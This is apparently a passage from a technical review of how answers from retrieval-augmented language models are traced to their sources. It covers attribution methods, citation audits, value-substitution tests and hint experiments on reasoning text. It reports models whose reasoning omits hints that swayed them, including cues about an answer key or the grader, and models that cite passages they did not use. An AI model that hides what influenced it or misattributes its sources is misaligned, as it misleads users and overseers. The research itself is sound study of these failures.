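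The leave-one-out score correctly predicts that deleting passage 2 alone would change almost nothing. The Shapley value of 0.08 is a better guide to whether the passage contributed to the answer, but it doesn't match the effect of any actual deletion, since deleting one passage lowers the probability by 0.01 and deleting both lowers it by 0.16. An engineer deciding whether to drop a document from the index needs the leave-one-out score, and one investigating where a date came from needs the Shapley value.

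ContextCite would detect the effect of both passages, since a quarter of its random selections leave out both. But its linear model gives each passage one fixed weight. If we ignore LASSO's shrinkage, the model fitted to the four rows above predicts a probability of about 0.85 without the two passages, while the true probability is 0.80. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest leaving a few removals out of the fit and using them to check for errors of this kind.

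The remaining 0.80 comes from the question, the instructions, the other three passages and the model's memory. The scores for passages 2 and 4 don't show how much each of these contributes. An engineer can learn more by removing passages 1, 3 and 5 as well. If the probability stays near 0.80, it probably comes from the model's memory. The probability might instead rise, because passage 3 gives the year 1887 and could be making the wrong date more likely. In that case passage 3 would have a negative score.

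Five passages form only 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so approximating their Shapley values is unnecessary. Computing the exact values takes 32 calls, as many as the version of ContextCite that uses the fewest. Ten passages would take 1,024 calls.

An investigator without access to token probabilities has to run each version many times and count the answers. Separating 0.96 from 0.95 by two standard errors takes about 3,400 runs of each version, while separating 0.96 from 0.80 takes only about 30. The investigator should therefore start by removing all the passages that give the same answer.

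### Faster and finer methods

Most later methods are designed either to reduce the compute needed for scoring on long contexts or to trace an answer to single tokens. They differ a good deal in the compute and model access they require.

| Method | Access | Unit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Token probabilities | Passage or sentence | One call per unit, plus one |
| ContextCite | Token probabilities | Usually the sentence | 32 to 256 calls |
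| AttriBoT | Token probabilities; control of the model's cache and a smaller related model for the full speed-up | Sentence or paragraph | As leave-one-out or fewer, with most calls on the smaller model |
| TracLLM | Token probabilities, or only the output in a rougher version | Passage | Calls grow with the logarithm of the number of passages |
| TokenShapley | Internal activations | Token | No removals; a search through stored activations |
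| MIRAGE | Weights, for gradients | Token | About four times the computation of ARC-JSD |
| ARC-JSD | Probabilities of all possible next tokens | Sentence | One call per sentence, plus one |

AttriBoT, by Liu and colleagues, speeds up leave-one-out in three ways. It reuses computation for the part of the prompt before the removed text. It removes whole paragraphs first, then examines sentences only in the paragraphs that matter. It also runs most of the removals on a smaller model from the same family. Together, these can make scoring more than 300 times faster. On HotpotQA, the scores of an 8-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.94 with those of a 70-billion-parameter model, and a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. Using a smaller model looks riskier for famous facts, because a small model that hasn't memorized when the Eiffel Tower was finished would depend on passage 2 more than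 the large one did.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches the context by elimination. To find the five most influential of 200 passages, it forms ten groups, scores each group, keeps the best five, splits each of those in half and repeats until each group is a single passage. It can score groups with Shapley values, averaging only the largest fifth or so of the gains from adding a group to others, because a passage may matter only when another passage it depends on is already present.

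Their tests show that leave-one-out works poorly when passages repeat the same information. They hid the same malicious instruction five times in each long document and used each method to find the passages containing it. Leave-one-out's precision, the share of flagged passages that were malicious, was only 0.17 to 0.21, compared with 0.72 to 0.90 for ContextCite and 0.94 to 0.98 for TracLLM. A much simpler method, which gives the model each passage alone and records the probability of the answer, matched TracLLM on two of the three datasets and was 0.01 behind on the third. It took about 5 seconds per question, while TracLLM took 6 to 11 minutes. The simpler method worked because each planted passage was enough to produce the answer. It should fail when the answer needs two passages together, such as one saying that Alice is taller than Bob and another saying that Bob is taller than Charlie.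 It is a sensible first step for a question about a single date.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, also remove one sentence at a time, but their method, ARC-JSD, compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token, not only for the one it wrote. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and has a fixed maximum. ARC-JSD was on average about 10.7% more accurate than its rivals at picking the sentence that the benchmark's labels marked as containing the evidence. This shows that it finds sentences that support the answer, which need not be the ones that influenced the model. On MuSiQue, where contexts average 94 sentences, it needs less computation than ContextCite with 256 calls and more than ContextCite with 32. ARC-JSD should also share leave-one-out's trouble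 with duplicates, since it never removes two sentences together.

For finer detail, *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) describes MIRAGE, which first finds the answer words whose probabilities shift when the context is present, then uses gradients to trace each shift to particular tokens. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, store an activation for the text leading up to each token in the context. To explain "1889" in the answer, they find the places in the context where the preceding text is most similar to the text before "1889", and count the token that follows each place as a vote for what comes next. Each token's score is its exact Shapley value in this vote, which they compute without gradients or removals.

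The vote is a stand-in for the model, so passage 2 can score well because it mentions 1889 after similar words, whether or not the model relied on it. Trinh and colleagues compared the scores with the effects of actual removals on HotpotQA, using Llama 3 8B, and found a rank correlation of 0.12 for TokenShapley and 0.87 for ContextCite. The test favours ContextCite, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

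Two methods from 2026 address specific limits of the earlier ones. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate all the leave-one-out scores with a number of calls that does not grow with the length of the context. Instead of deleting a passage, they give it a weight from 0 to 1 that gradually hides it from the model's attention. The log-probability of the answer then varies smoothly with the weights, so a Taylor series around the full prompt can predict its value when a passage is completely hidden. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, gives the first-order term for every passage at once, and they estimate the higher-order terms using random directions. For a permitted error ε, the number of calls grows as √log(1/ε) / ε, and they prove that no method with the same kind of access can improve on this rate. The guarantee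 holds only if the higher-order terms shrink fast enough. They checked four terms on a 1-billion-parameter model with 12 passages, a case where they say plain deletion may be quicker. Because the method still estimates leave-one-out scores, even a perfect estimate would give passages 2 and 4 a score of 0.01 each.

*Tokengeist* (2026) deals with answers that depend on earlier steps, such as an age computed from a birth year. With reasoning models, removing the passages barely affects the final answer if the reasoning text stays in place and already contains the needed fact, such as "1889". Tokengeist traces the answer to the step it depended on, then traces that step, and continues until it reaches a source. With ContextCite used for scoring on Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of true sources found in agent conversations from 41.6% to 85.7%.

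### When the model already knows the content

All of these methods can remove a passage from the input, but not what the model learned in training. Trinh and colleagues tested how this affects the scores of ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. They used 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six passages. Three passages came from a collection on which they fine-tuned the model, which means training it further, and three from a collection they held back, so they could compare the scores before and after the model had learned half the material. The training clearly worked, as accuracy without any passages rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3 8B.

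They used four measures:

- The **base-model score** is about the original model and takes the k passages that a method ranks highest. One part of it is how much of the accuracy gained from the full context those passages provide alone, and the other is how much of the gain disappears without them. (Researchers often call such tests sufficiency and comprehensiveness.) The score is the square root of the product of the two.
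- **Consistency** is how far a method's rankings before and after fine-tuning agree, with most weight on the top places.
- The **preservation score** is the harmonic mean of the base-model score and consistency.
- **Source separation** is the share of passages that a method correctly sorts into those the model trained on and those it did not. Guessing gives 0.5.

The table shows the results with k = 3. Each cell lists Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B in that order.

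| Method | Base-model score | Consistency | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.56, 0.49, 0.38 | 0.42, 0.39, 0.56 | 0.48, 0.43, 0.45 |
| AttriBoT | 0.43, 0.42, 0.43 | 0.36, 0.34, 0.47 | 0.39, 0.38, 0.45 |
| TracLLM | 0.53, 0.65, 0.66 | 0.36, 0.34, 0.37 | 0.43, 0.45, 0.47 |
| TokenShapley | 0.13, 0.53, 0.45 | 0.43, 0.42, 0.46 | 0.20, 0.47, 0.45 |

TracLLM was best at finding useful passages, with the top base-model score in seven of the nine combinations of model and k, but its rankings were among the least stable. Consistency was low for every method, and several results were barely better than the score of about 0.33 expected from two random orderings of six passages. After fine-tuning, the scores themselves also fell for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which depend on the probability of the answer. TokenShapley's scores hardly changed, presumably because it compares activations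 instead. No method was noticeably better than guessing at source separation, where the highest result was 0.52.

The source separation result is less damaging than it looks. These methods were not designed to sort passages by origin, so Trinh and colleagues had to add their own rule to turn each score into a label. The test also included only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without any passages. For such a question, removing an unfamiliar passage may change as little as removing a familiar one, which would leave very little difference in the scores for any rule to use. The low consistency is more worrying, although fine-tuning on unrelated text might also disturb the rankings. A comparison with a model trained that way would help show how much of the change is due to the overlap in knowledge.

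Researchers also disagree about whether a passage's score should depend on what the model has already learned. Trinh and colleagues hold that a passage supporting the answer still contributes when the model has learned the same fact, so its score should stay the same. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had already defended the opposite view. Their scores measure what causes the model to give its answer, so if the model would have answered 1889 without passage 2, a low score correctly reflects the passage's small effect. On this view, a passage's score should change when the model learns the fact in that passage.

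The defence seems right about what the number means. A user who wants to know whether a passage supports an answer can read the passage, and a score that stayed high regardless of the model would add little to that. But a low score doesn't prove that the model ignored the passage. The model may have copied 1889 from passage 2, even though it would have given the same year from memory without the passage. Removing the passage can't distinguish this from a case where the model never used it. Shapley values don't help either. They divide the credit between passages 2 and 4 because an engineer can remove each of them, but nobody can remove the model's memory for a single run.

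An investigator should therefore always run the question without any passages too. If the answer becomes unlikely, the model's memory was not enough and the passage scores are informative. If the answer stays likely, low scores mean only that the model did not need the passages. The investigator then needs a different kind of test, such as changing the year in the passage to see whether the answer changes to match.

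## Checking whether a citation names the source the model used

When an answer cites passage 2 for the year 1889, a reader will probably assume that the passage gives that year and that the model got it from there. Most research on citations tests only the first assumption.

### How systems produce citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways that systems add citations to answers. In the simplest, the model answers from memory and the system looks for matching pages afterwards, as RARR does. In another, the model reads retrieved passages and answers without citing them, and then a second search finds pages to link, which may differ from the ones the model read. Wallat and colleagues call both kinds of citation unfaithful by design, because the choice of link doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer. In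 other systems, the model writes the citations as part of its answer. These citations may reflect what the model used, but they aren't guaranteed to.

A citation marker is only a few tokens, and ordinary training doesn't tie its number to a particular passage. *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the marker's vector with the average of the word vectors in the passage it stands for, then trains the model to match the two. This raised citation quality by an average of 5.8% over the best earlier method. The benchmark measures whether cited passages support the answer, so the gain doesn't show that the citations more often name the passages the model used. The paper also describes methods that add citations afterwards by reading the attention or hidden states of the model that wrote the answer.

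### How a support check works

The usual standard is attribution to identified sources (AIS), which Hannah Rashkin and colleagues formalised. Roughly, a statement passes if a reader could truthfully put "according to this source" in front of it. Bernd Bohnet and colleagues automated this check with an entailment model, which is trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Tianyu Gao and colleagues based the ALCE benchmark on the same idea, and most later work has adopted its rules.

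*The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mody, 2026) defines ALCE's two citation scores. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited passages, taken together, entail. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their sentence. A citation counts as precise if the cited passages together entail the sentence and either this passage entails it alone or the others do not entail it without this one.

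Suppose the system writes "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889" and cites passage 2, which gives the year, and passage 5, which is about repainting. Recall is 1 because the two passages together support the sentence, and precision is one half because passage 5 adds no support. If the system instead cites passage 2 and passage 4, which also gives the year, both scores are 1, even if the model took the year from only one of them, or from neither.

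Small details of the scoring can change the measured precision of citations. Mody's code at first gave credit to a citation that on its own supported the sentence, even when the cited passages together failed the entailment model's check. Correcting this lowered precision from 0.56 to 0.51 on ASQA, a benchmark of ambiguous factual questions, although the answers were the same.

The result of a citation check also depends on which text the checker reads. Some systems summarise the retrieved passages before the model sees them, and the citations then refer to the summaries. With one such summariser on ASQA, Mody measured a citation precision of 0.86 against the summaries and 0.12 against the original passages. The second figure is uncertain because Mody looked for each summary's source among only ten candidate snippets, tested them one at a time, and used the same entailment model to find the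 sources and to score the citations. Still, readers can open only the original page, so operators should check citations against it.

### Audits of deployed assistants

In an early audit from 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang found that citations fully supported only about half the sentences AI search engines wrote. Later audits cover newer products but measure different things.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine search and "deep research" products on 303 questions. Deep research products search many times and write a long report. Just over half the questions were on debated topics, and the rest came from experts in various fields. The results describe the products as of August 27, 2025.

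| Product | Relevant statements that no listed source supported | Citations that supported their statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

The exact figures may not be reliable. The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, not 50.3%. Perplexity's two numbers are hard to reconcile unless most of its sound citations were attached to statements that the automatic judge classed as irrelevant to the question. The judge's ratings of whether sources supported statements correlated with human ratings at only 0.62. The gap between GPT-5 deep research and the rest is probably too large for these problems to explain, but they could explain smaller differences.

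Google's AI Overviews, the written answers above its search results, did much better in an audit by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). They ran 55,393 trending searches between March 13 and April 21 and split the resulting overviews into 98,020 claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. They did not mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with each other on 1.4%. One overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, while its sources described a flyby.

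This doesn't show that citations improved between the two audits. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited, so a link beside the wrong sentence did not count as an error. Their searches were also mostly about sport and entertainment. However, their checker could not read pages on YouTube, Facebook and similar sites, which Google cites often, so it may have missed some support. The credibility of the cited sites was largely unrelated to whether they supported the claims.

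Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, had access to the search results that the model received but did not cite, which the other audits lacked. They collected conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran 1,000 prompts through the companies' APIs. The citation directly after a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases, and other citations in the same response supported some of the rest. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported only by a search result that the response never cited. At least 15% to 20% had no support in anything the system retrieved. Only 1% to 2% of citations had invented web addresses.

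Uncited search results matter to an investigator because the citations may leave out the page that shaped the answer. On its own platform, Grok cited fewer than 2% of the pages its searches returned, and DeepSeek cited about a third. But a match between the answer and a page doesn't prove that the model used that page, whether or not it was cited.

Citation rates also differ between APIs and products. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers to mental health questions, 19.8% of answers through APIs had no citation, compared with 7.3% of answers from the matching products. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini searched the web for only half of its API requests and answered the rest at length without sources.

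### Correct citations and faithful ones

All of these audits measure whether a citation is correct, meaning that the source supports the statement. Wallat and colleagues call a correct citation faithful if the model retrieved the cited passage and the passage had a causal effect on the statement. If the model gets 1889 from training and then looks for a passage that agrees, its citation of passage 2 is correct but unfaithful, which they call post-rationalisation.

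The causal condition is hard to test directly because removing a passage does not always show whether the model used it. Wallat and colleagues propose tests that a faithful citation should pass. For example, adding irrelevant text to the context should not change the citation if the answer stays the same.

Researchers tested whether Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations, cites the sources it uses. They took a short phrase, usually two to four tokens long, that the model had backed with a citation, and pasted it into another document without the surrounding facts. They then asked the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the answer, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases if it was a random document, 57% if it was a relevant document the model had not cited before, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

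Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a control in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After they pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer and cited that summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

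The control measures how often the model would have cited the passage anyway. For passages that the answer already cited elsewhere, the control rate is 100%, and the model cited the doctored version somewhere in 79% to 90% of answers, so the planted words made citation less common. For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the control rate is zero, and the planted words led to the citation in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points.

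These results are good evidence that the model partly chooses citations by matching words, but weaker evidence about where the answer came from. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the right article, rather than from memory, and then cited the wrong one.

### Changing the year in every passage

Value substitution tests the source of the answer more directly than deletion does, because changing a date in the passages makes them conflict with the model's memory. The date in the answer then indicates which one the model used. The test for the Eiffel Tower question goes as follows.

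1. Pick a value that appears in both the answer and the passages, here 1889. If it also appears in the question, the test won't work, because the model could read it there.
2. Replace it with a false value, say 1893, in every passage and every title. Passage 2 now dates the completion to March 1893, and passage 4 describes the World's Fair of 1893.
3. Ask the same question with the same instructions and settings.
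4. Read the year in the new answer. If it is 1893, the model took the year from the passages. If it is 1889, the model relied on memory. If the answer contains neither year, the test is undecided.

An answer that gives both years needs closer reading. The model may write that the passages give 1893 as the year the tower was completed, but that this looks like a mistake for 1889. In that case, the model has used both the passages and its memory, and the answer makes this clear.

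The edit has to remove every clue to the true date. A sentence saying that the tower opened "two years after work began in 1887" would reveal it, as would a web address containing 1889. The false value should also be believable. 1893 is a slightly awkward choice because Chicago held a famous World's Fair that year, and a model that has learned this may give passage 4 less weight for a reason unrelated to the tower.

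The test changes every passage at once, so it shows whether the model used the context or its memory, but not which passage it used. To check the citation of passage 2, an engineer could put 1893 in passage 2 and 1891 in passage 4, then see which year the model gives and which passage it cites. The contradiction between the passages may change the model's behaviour, so it would be sensible to repeat the test with the years swapped.

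### How often answers come from memory

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran value substitution on six open models in *Cited but Unused*, with 800 ASQA questions per model and five retrieved passages per question. They counted a claim as coming from memory if the model repeated the original value after the substitution.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Claims from memory | Decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|
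| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% | 498 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | 6.5% | 417 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 | 8.3% | 456 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 8.2% | 426 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 | 13.3% | 420 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 15.7% | 446 |

Within the Qwen family, the rate rises with size, although the differences between the three largest models are less certain. Llama has a higher rate than a Qwen model nearly twice its size, so training matters too. The four models with 3 billion parameters or more still attached citations to 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about the same as for claims from the passages. For example, one model was given passages that dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, but it answered 1037 and cited two of those passages.

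The rates depend on how far the false value is from the true one. The main results come from dates moved by 18 to 40 years. With a shift of two to five years, such as from 1889 to 1893, the rate fell to 4.6% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 8.5% for the 14-billion one. With a shift of 120 to 200 years, it rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. A model is right to refuse to date the first iPhone to 1967, so the larger shifts partly measure resistance to absurd claims, and the small shift is a better guide to ordinary use. The rate also depends on the number of worked examples in the prompt. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it rose from 5.4% with none to 12.6% with four.

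In about a quarter of the largest Qwen model's records, the answer gave the false value but also included the true one and an objection to the source. Abbas and colleagues count these as answers from the passages, and leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Three human annotators judged 120 of the model's answers without seeing the labels, and their majority agreed with the labels 83% of the time. In nearly all the disagreements, the annotators attributed the answer to memory.

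An earlier version of the experiment gave higher rates because it changed the passages but not their titles. If a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" had the year 2029 in its text, a model that took the right year from the title appeared to be answering from memory. Correcting this and dropping questions that contained the value lowered the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. The team found the error because annotators kept disagreeing with the labels, which is a good reason to have people read a sample of any automatic test.

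The models are also small by current standards, and nobody has shown that the trend continues to the largest commercial ones. The test needs a value it can swap, which in practice means a number. About 70% of the ASQA answers had one, compared with only 17% to 22% of the answers on two other benchmarks. Abbas and colleagues also discarded 19% to 24% of records as undecided. Finally, a model may use a passage that agrees with its memory but reject the same passage after an edit, in which case the test mislabels the original answer.

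### Whether anything cheaper can detect it

Value substitution requires generating a new answer for every claim, so Abbas and colleagues looked for a score that could identify claims from memory without generating new answers. They compared ten methods by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The table shows averages over the six models.

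| Method | What it measures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence at the value | How far the probabilities for the disputed token differ with and without the passages | 0.789 |
| Change in entropy at the value | How much more certain the passages make the model of that token | 0.788 |
| ConSens | How expected the whole sentence is with and without the passages | 0.699 |
| Sufficiency | How likely the claim remains with only the relevant passage | 0.674 |
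| Sentence likelihood | Change in the sentence's probability without the passages | 0.669 |
| Leave-one-out, total | Sum of the drops from removing each passage | 0.615 |
| Leave-one-out, largest | Biggest single drop | 0.613 |
| Necessity | Drop when the relevant passage is missing | 0.594 |
| Support check | Whether a passage entails the claim | 0.514 |
| TrustMargin | Gap in likelihood between the answers that memory and the passages favour | 0.462 |

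They reimplemented the quantities behind these methods and did not run the published systems, except for ContextCite. They ran ContextCite separately on one model, and it scored 0.507.

The support check did no better than chance on any model, and three other entailment models did no better. Abbas and colleagues' explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the check passes. This is true in ordinary use, where passage 2 says 1889 whether or not the model needed it, and no support check could detect the difference. But it doesn't explain their result, because their checker read edited passages that contradicted every claim from memory. A good checker should have caught nearly all of those claims, but theirs gave them a slightly higher average score than the others on the model they examined most closely. The experiment therefore shows mainly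 that these entailment models overlook a wrong year, which is a separate concern because many audits rely on similar checks.

The two best methods are limited because they compare the model's probabilities with and without the passages, which mostly detects whether the model could produce the value without them. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could do this for 220 claims, but it still followed the edited passages in 191 of them. On the 220 claims, the entropy method's AUROC fell to 0.651. The method also has to be given the disputed token. When it had to search the answer for the most suspicious number instead, its AUROC on the Qwen model fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

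### When flagging is worth it

An operator could still use such a score to put a warning beside suspicious citations. Whether this helps depends on precision, here the share of flagged claims that really came from memory. Let a false flag cost 1 and a missed claim cost c. Each correct flag then saves c and each wrong one costs 1, so 100 flags at precision p have a net value of

100 × [ p × c − (1 − p) ] = 100 × [ p × (1 + c) − 1 ]

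Flagging does more good than harm only if its precision, p, is greater than 1/(1 + c), where c is how many times as bad a miss is as a false flag. The best precision that Abbas and colleagues report is 0.45, so of 100 flags, 45 would be right and 55 wrong. If a miss and a false flag are equally bad, the net harm to the operator equals that of 55 − 45 = 10 false flags. If a miss is three times as bad, the net benefit equals avoiding the harm of 45 × 3 − 55 = 80 false flags.

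The precision of 0.45 is the best result on the best of six models, and most systems will probably have lower precision. At a precision of 0.20, the same 100 flags would result in a net loss of 20, even with c at 3. For three of the six models, no amount of flagging reduced the total cost at that ratio.

The operator has to choose c, which may be below 1 for many products. If the Eiffel Tower's date came from memory and is right, a missing warning does little harm, while readers who see frequent false warnings learn to ignore them all. For a drug dose or a point of law, c could be much larger. There, the operator may do better to run value substitution on the few most important claims, since it requires only one extra answer per claim and no access to the model's probabilities.

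### What decides whether a model cites

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that determine whether it adds a citation. They gave the model pairs of prompts that differed only in the document. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", one document said that Kampala was the capital, and the other was a sentence of the same form about something else. After the answer, they compared the model's scores for two next tokens, the bracket that opens a citation and the full stop that ends the sentence.

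They then used activation patching, which copies the activations at one point in the model from one run into the other and measures how much the preference for a citation changes. The earliest activations that mattered were at the word "Uganda" in the document, in the model's first layer. The next were at "Uganda" in the question. The question was identical in both runs, so the activations there must have carried information about the document, probably that the same name had already appeared. Components in layers 10 to 20 then contributed, and later ones shifted the choice towards the bracket or the full stop.

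Several components together controlled the decision. Disrupting one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the preference for a citation, but restoring any one head usually recovered only 10% to 30%. Strengthening the whole group by a fifth restored over 90% of missing citations, and weakening the relevant parts removed 9 of 13 unwanted ones. The same components had some effect on questions with several documents, where the share of answers citing exactly the right set rose only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

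Patching shows that these components affect whether this model cites, because changing them changes the outcome. It locates the components but doesn't trace the paths between them. van Dort and Heuss conclude that a shallow process, running alongside the one that produces the answer, may determine whether the model cites. Consistent with this, they found that the activations at the answer were not among the most decisive. But they didn't map how the model produces the answer, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap.

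The design may also favour the explanation that the model matches names. If the irrelevant document is about another country, the model can tell the two prompts apart by names alone. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda without naming its capital. If the model still added a citation, that would be much stronger evidence that it matches names without checking whether the document gives the capital.

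### What a supporting citation is still good for

One reply is that most readers want to know whether the tower was completed in 1889, and they can check that in passage 2 however the model got the year. Abbas and colleagues argue that a passage cannot confirm a claim unless the model got the claim from it. This seems wrong as a general rule. If the model got the date from its training data and an independent passage gives the same date, the reader arguably has two pieces of evidence, rather than the one they would have if the model had copied the date from the passage.

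The reply has limits, though, because a model that looks for a passage to match its answer may pass over others that disagree. If passage 2 said 1889 and two better sources said 1890, citing only passage 2 would be correct but misleading. Wallat and colleagues add that legal and medical documents can be hard to interpret, so a reader may be unable to check the support and may rely on the citation as a sign that the model worked from the source.

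Faithfulness also matters to operators when they change the index. If a hospital replaces an old dosage guideline, a system that uses its retrieved passages will start giving the new dose. One that answers from memory may keep giving the old dose beside a link to the new guideline. A support check that compares numbers could catch the error then, but value substitution could have revealed the risk before the update, when the model's memory still matched the guideline.

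## Reading the reasons the model gives

Value substitution can show that a year came from the passages and not from memory, but it can't show why the model preferred one passage to another. An investigator can look for the reason in what the model wrote. Its value as evidence depends partly on whether the model wrote it before or after the answer.

### Self-explanations and reasoning text

A self-explanation is a reason the model gives when asked, after answering, why it gave that answer. If a user asks "Why 1889?" and the model replies that passage 2 gives the date, the reply can't have caused the answer, because the answer came first. The model generates the reply like any other text, and it is likely to mention passage 2 whether or not that passage affected the answer. The reply could still be accurate, since the model can draw on activations left over from writing the answer, but it isn't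 guaranteed to be. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, recount a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added 36 and 59 by carrying digits, although researchers who examined its internals found that it had partly used something like a lookup table.

A model writes its reasoning, which papers call chain of thought, before its final answer, and each token becomes part of the context for the tokens that follow. If the model writes "work began in 1887 and took two years", that sentence is an input when it generates the year in its answer, just as passage 2 is. The reasoning can therefore help produce the answer, but Tamera Lanham and colleagues point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) that the answer may already be determined before the model writes the first step. They test this by cutting the reasoning short and checking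 whether the answer changes.

Many products show only a summary of the reasoning, and a summary can't have influenced the answer either.

### Planting a hint

Hint experiments check whether reasoning text mentions something the researcher knows affected the answer. The researcher asks a question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researcher checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint. For example, someone could add "a historian I know says 1887" to the Eiffel Tower question. If the answer changes from 1889 to 1887 and the reasoning discusses only the foundations, the reasoning has left out the hint, which evidently affected the answer.

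Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early version in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, they reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter for the next question too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The explanations never mentioned the pattern, and when the letter was wrong, they gave detailed reasons for the wrong answer.

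In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. These figures, though they cover only two models, became the usual evidence that reasoning text is unreliable.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the design on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 multiple-choice questions from exams and graduate-level science. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and by the main count their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted it poorly.

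Young used two methods to decide whether the reasoning acknowledged a hint. In the main one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, by the main judge | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
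| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags around the question give this as the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor hint probably arises because the keyword search accepts any mention of the professor. A model passes the search if it writes "the professor thinks B, but let me work it out" and then settles on B for invented reasons, although it never writes that it followed the professor. Some switches may also have happened by chance, since Young asked each question only once without a hint.

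DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly twice its earlier 39%. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the provider may have updated the model, and that the judge accepted more as an acknowledgement. A rate from one study therefore can't be assumed to hold for another system. The ranking of hints by how often models mention them is more useful. Models seem less likely to mention social pressure than something that looks like cheating, and in ordinary question answering the likely influence is social, such as a user who has already said what they believe.

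Whether readers learn about the hint also depends on whether they see the model's reasoning or only its final answer. Young counted keywords separately in the two and found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers.

### Asking the model afterwards

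Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, compared what models write unprompted with what they report when asked. Eleven models answered exam questions containing a misleading hint and mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. Among the models with several hundred trials each, the rate ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The overall rate is not comparable with Young's because it includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and had little reason to mention it. If an interface returned only part of the reasoning, the count would also have missed any mention in the hidden part.

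Mehta then asked each model whether it had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced it. In 99.4% of trials the model answered that it had noticed one. Mehta concludes that models perceive hints and choose not to report them. The evidence doesn't establish this. The hint was still in the conversation, so the model could have found it only after the question drew attention to it, and a yes doesn't show that it registered the hint while answering.

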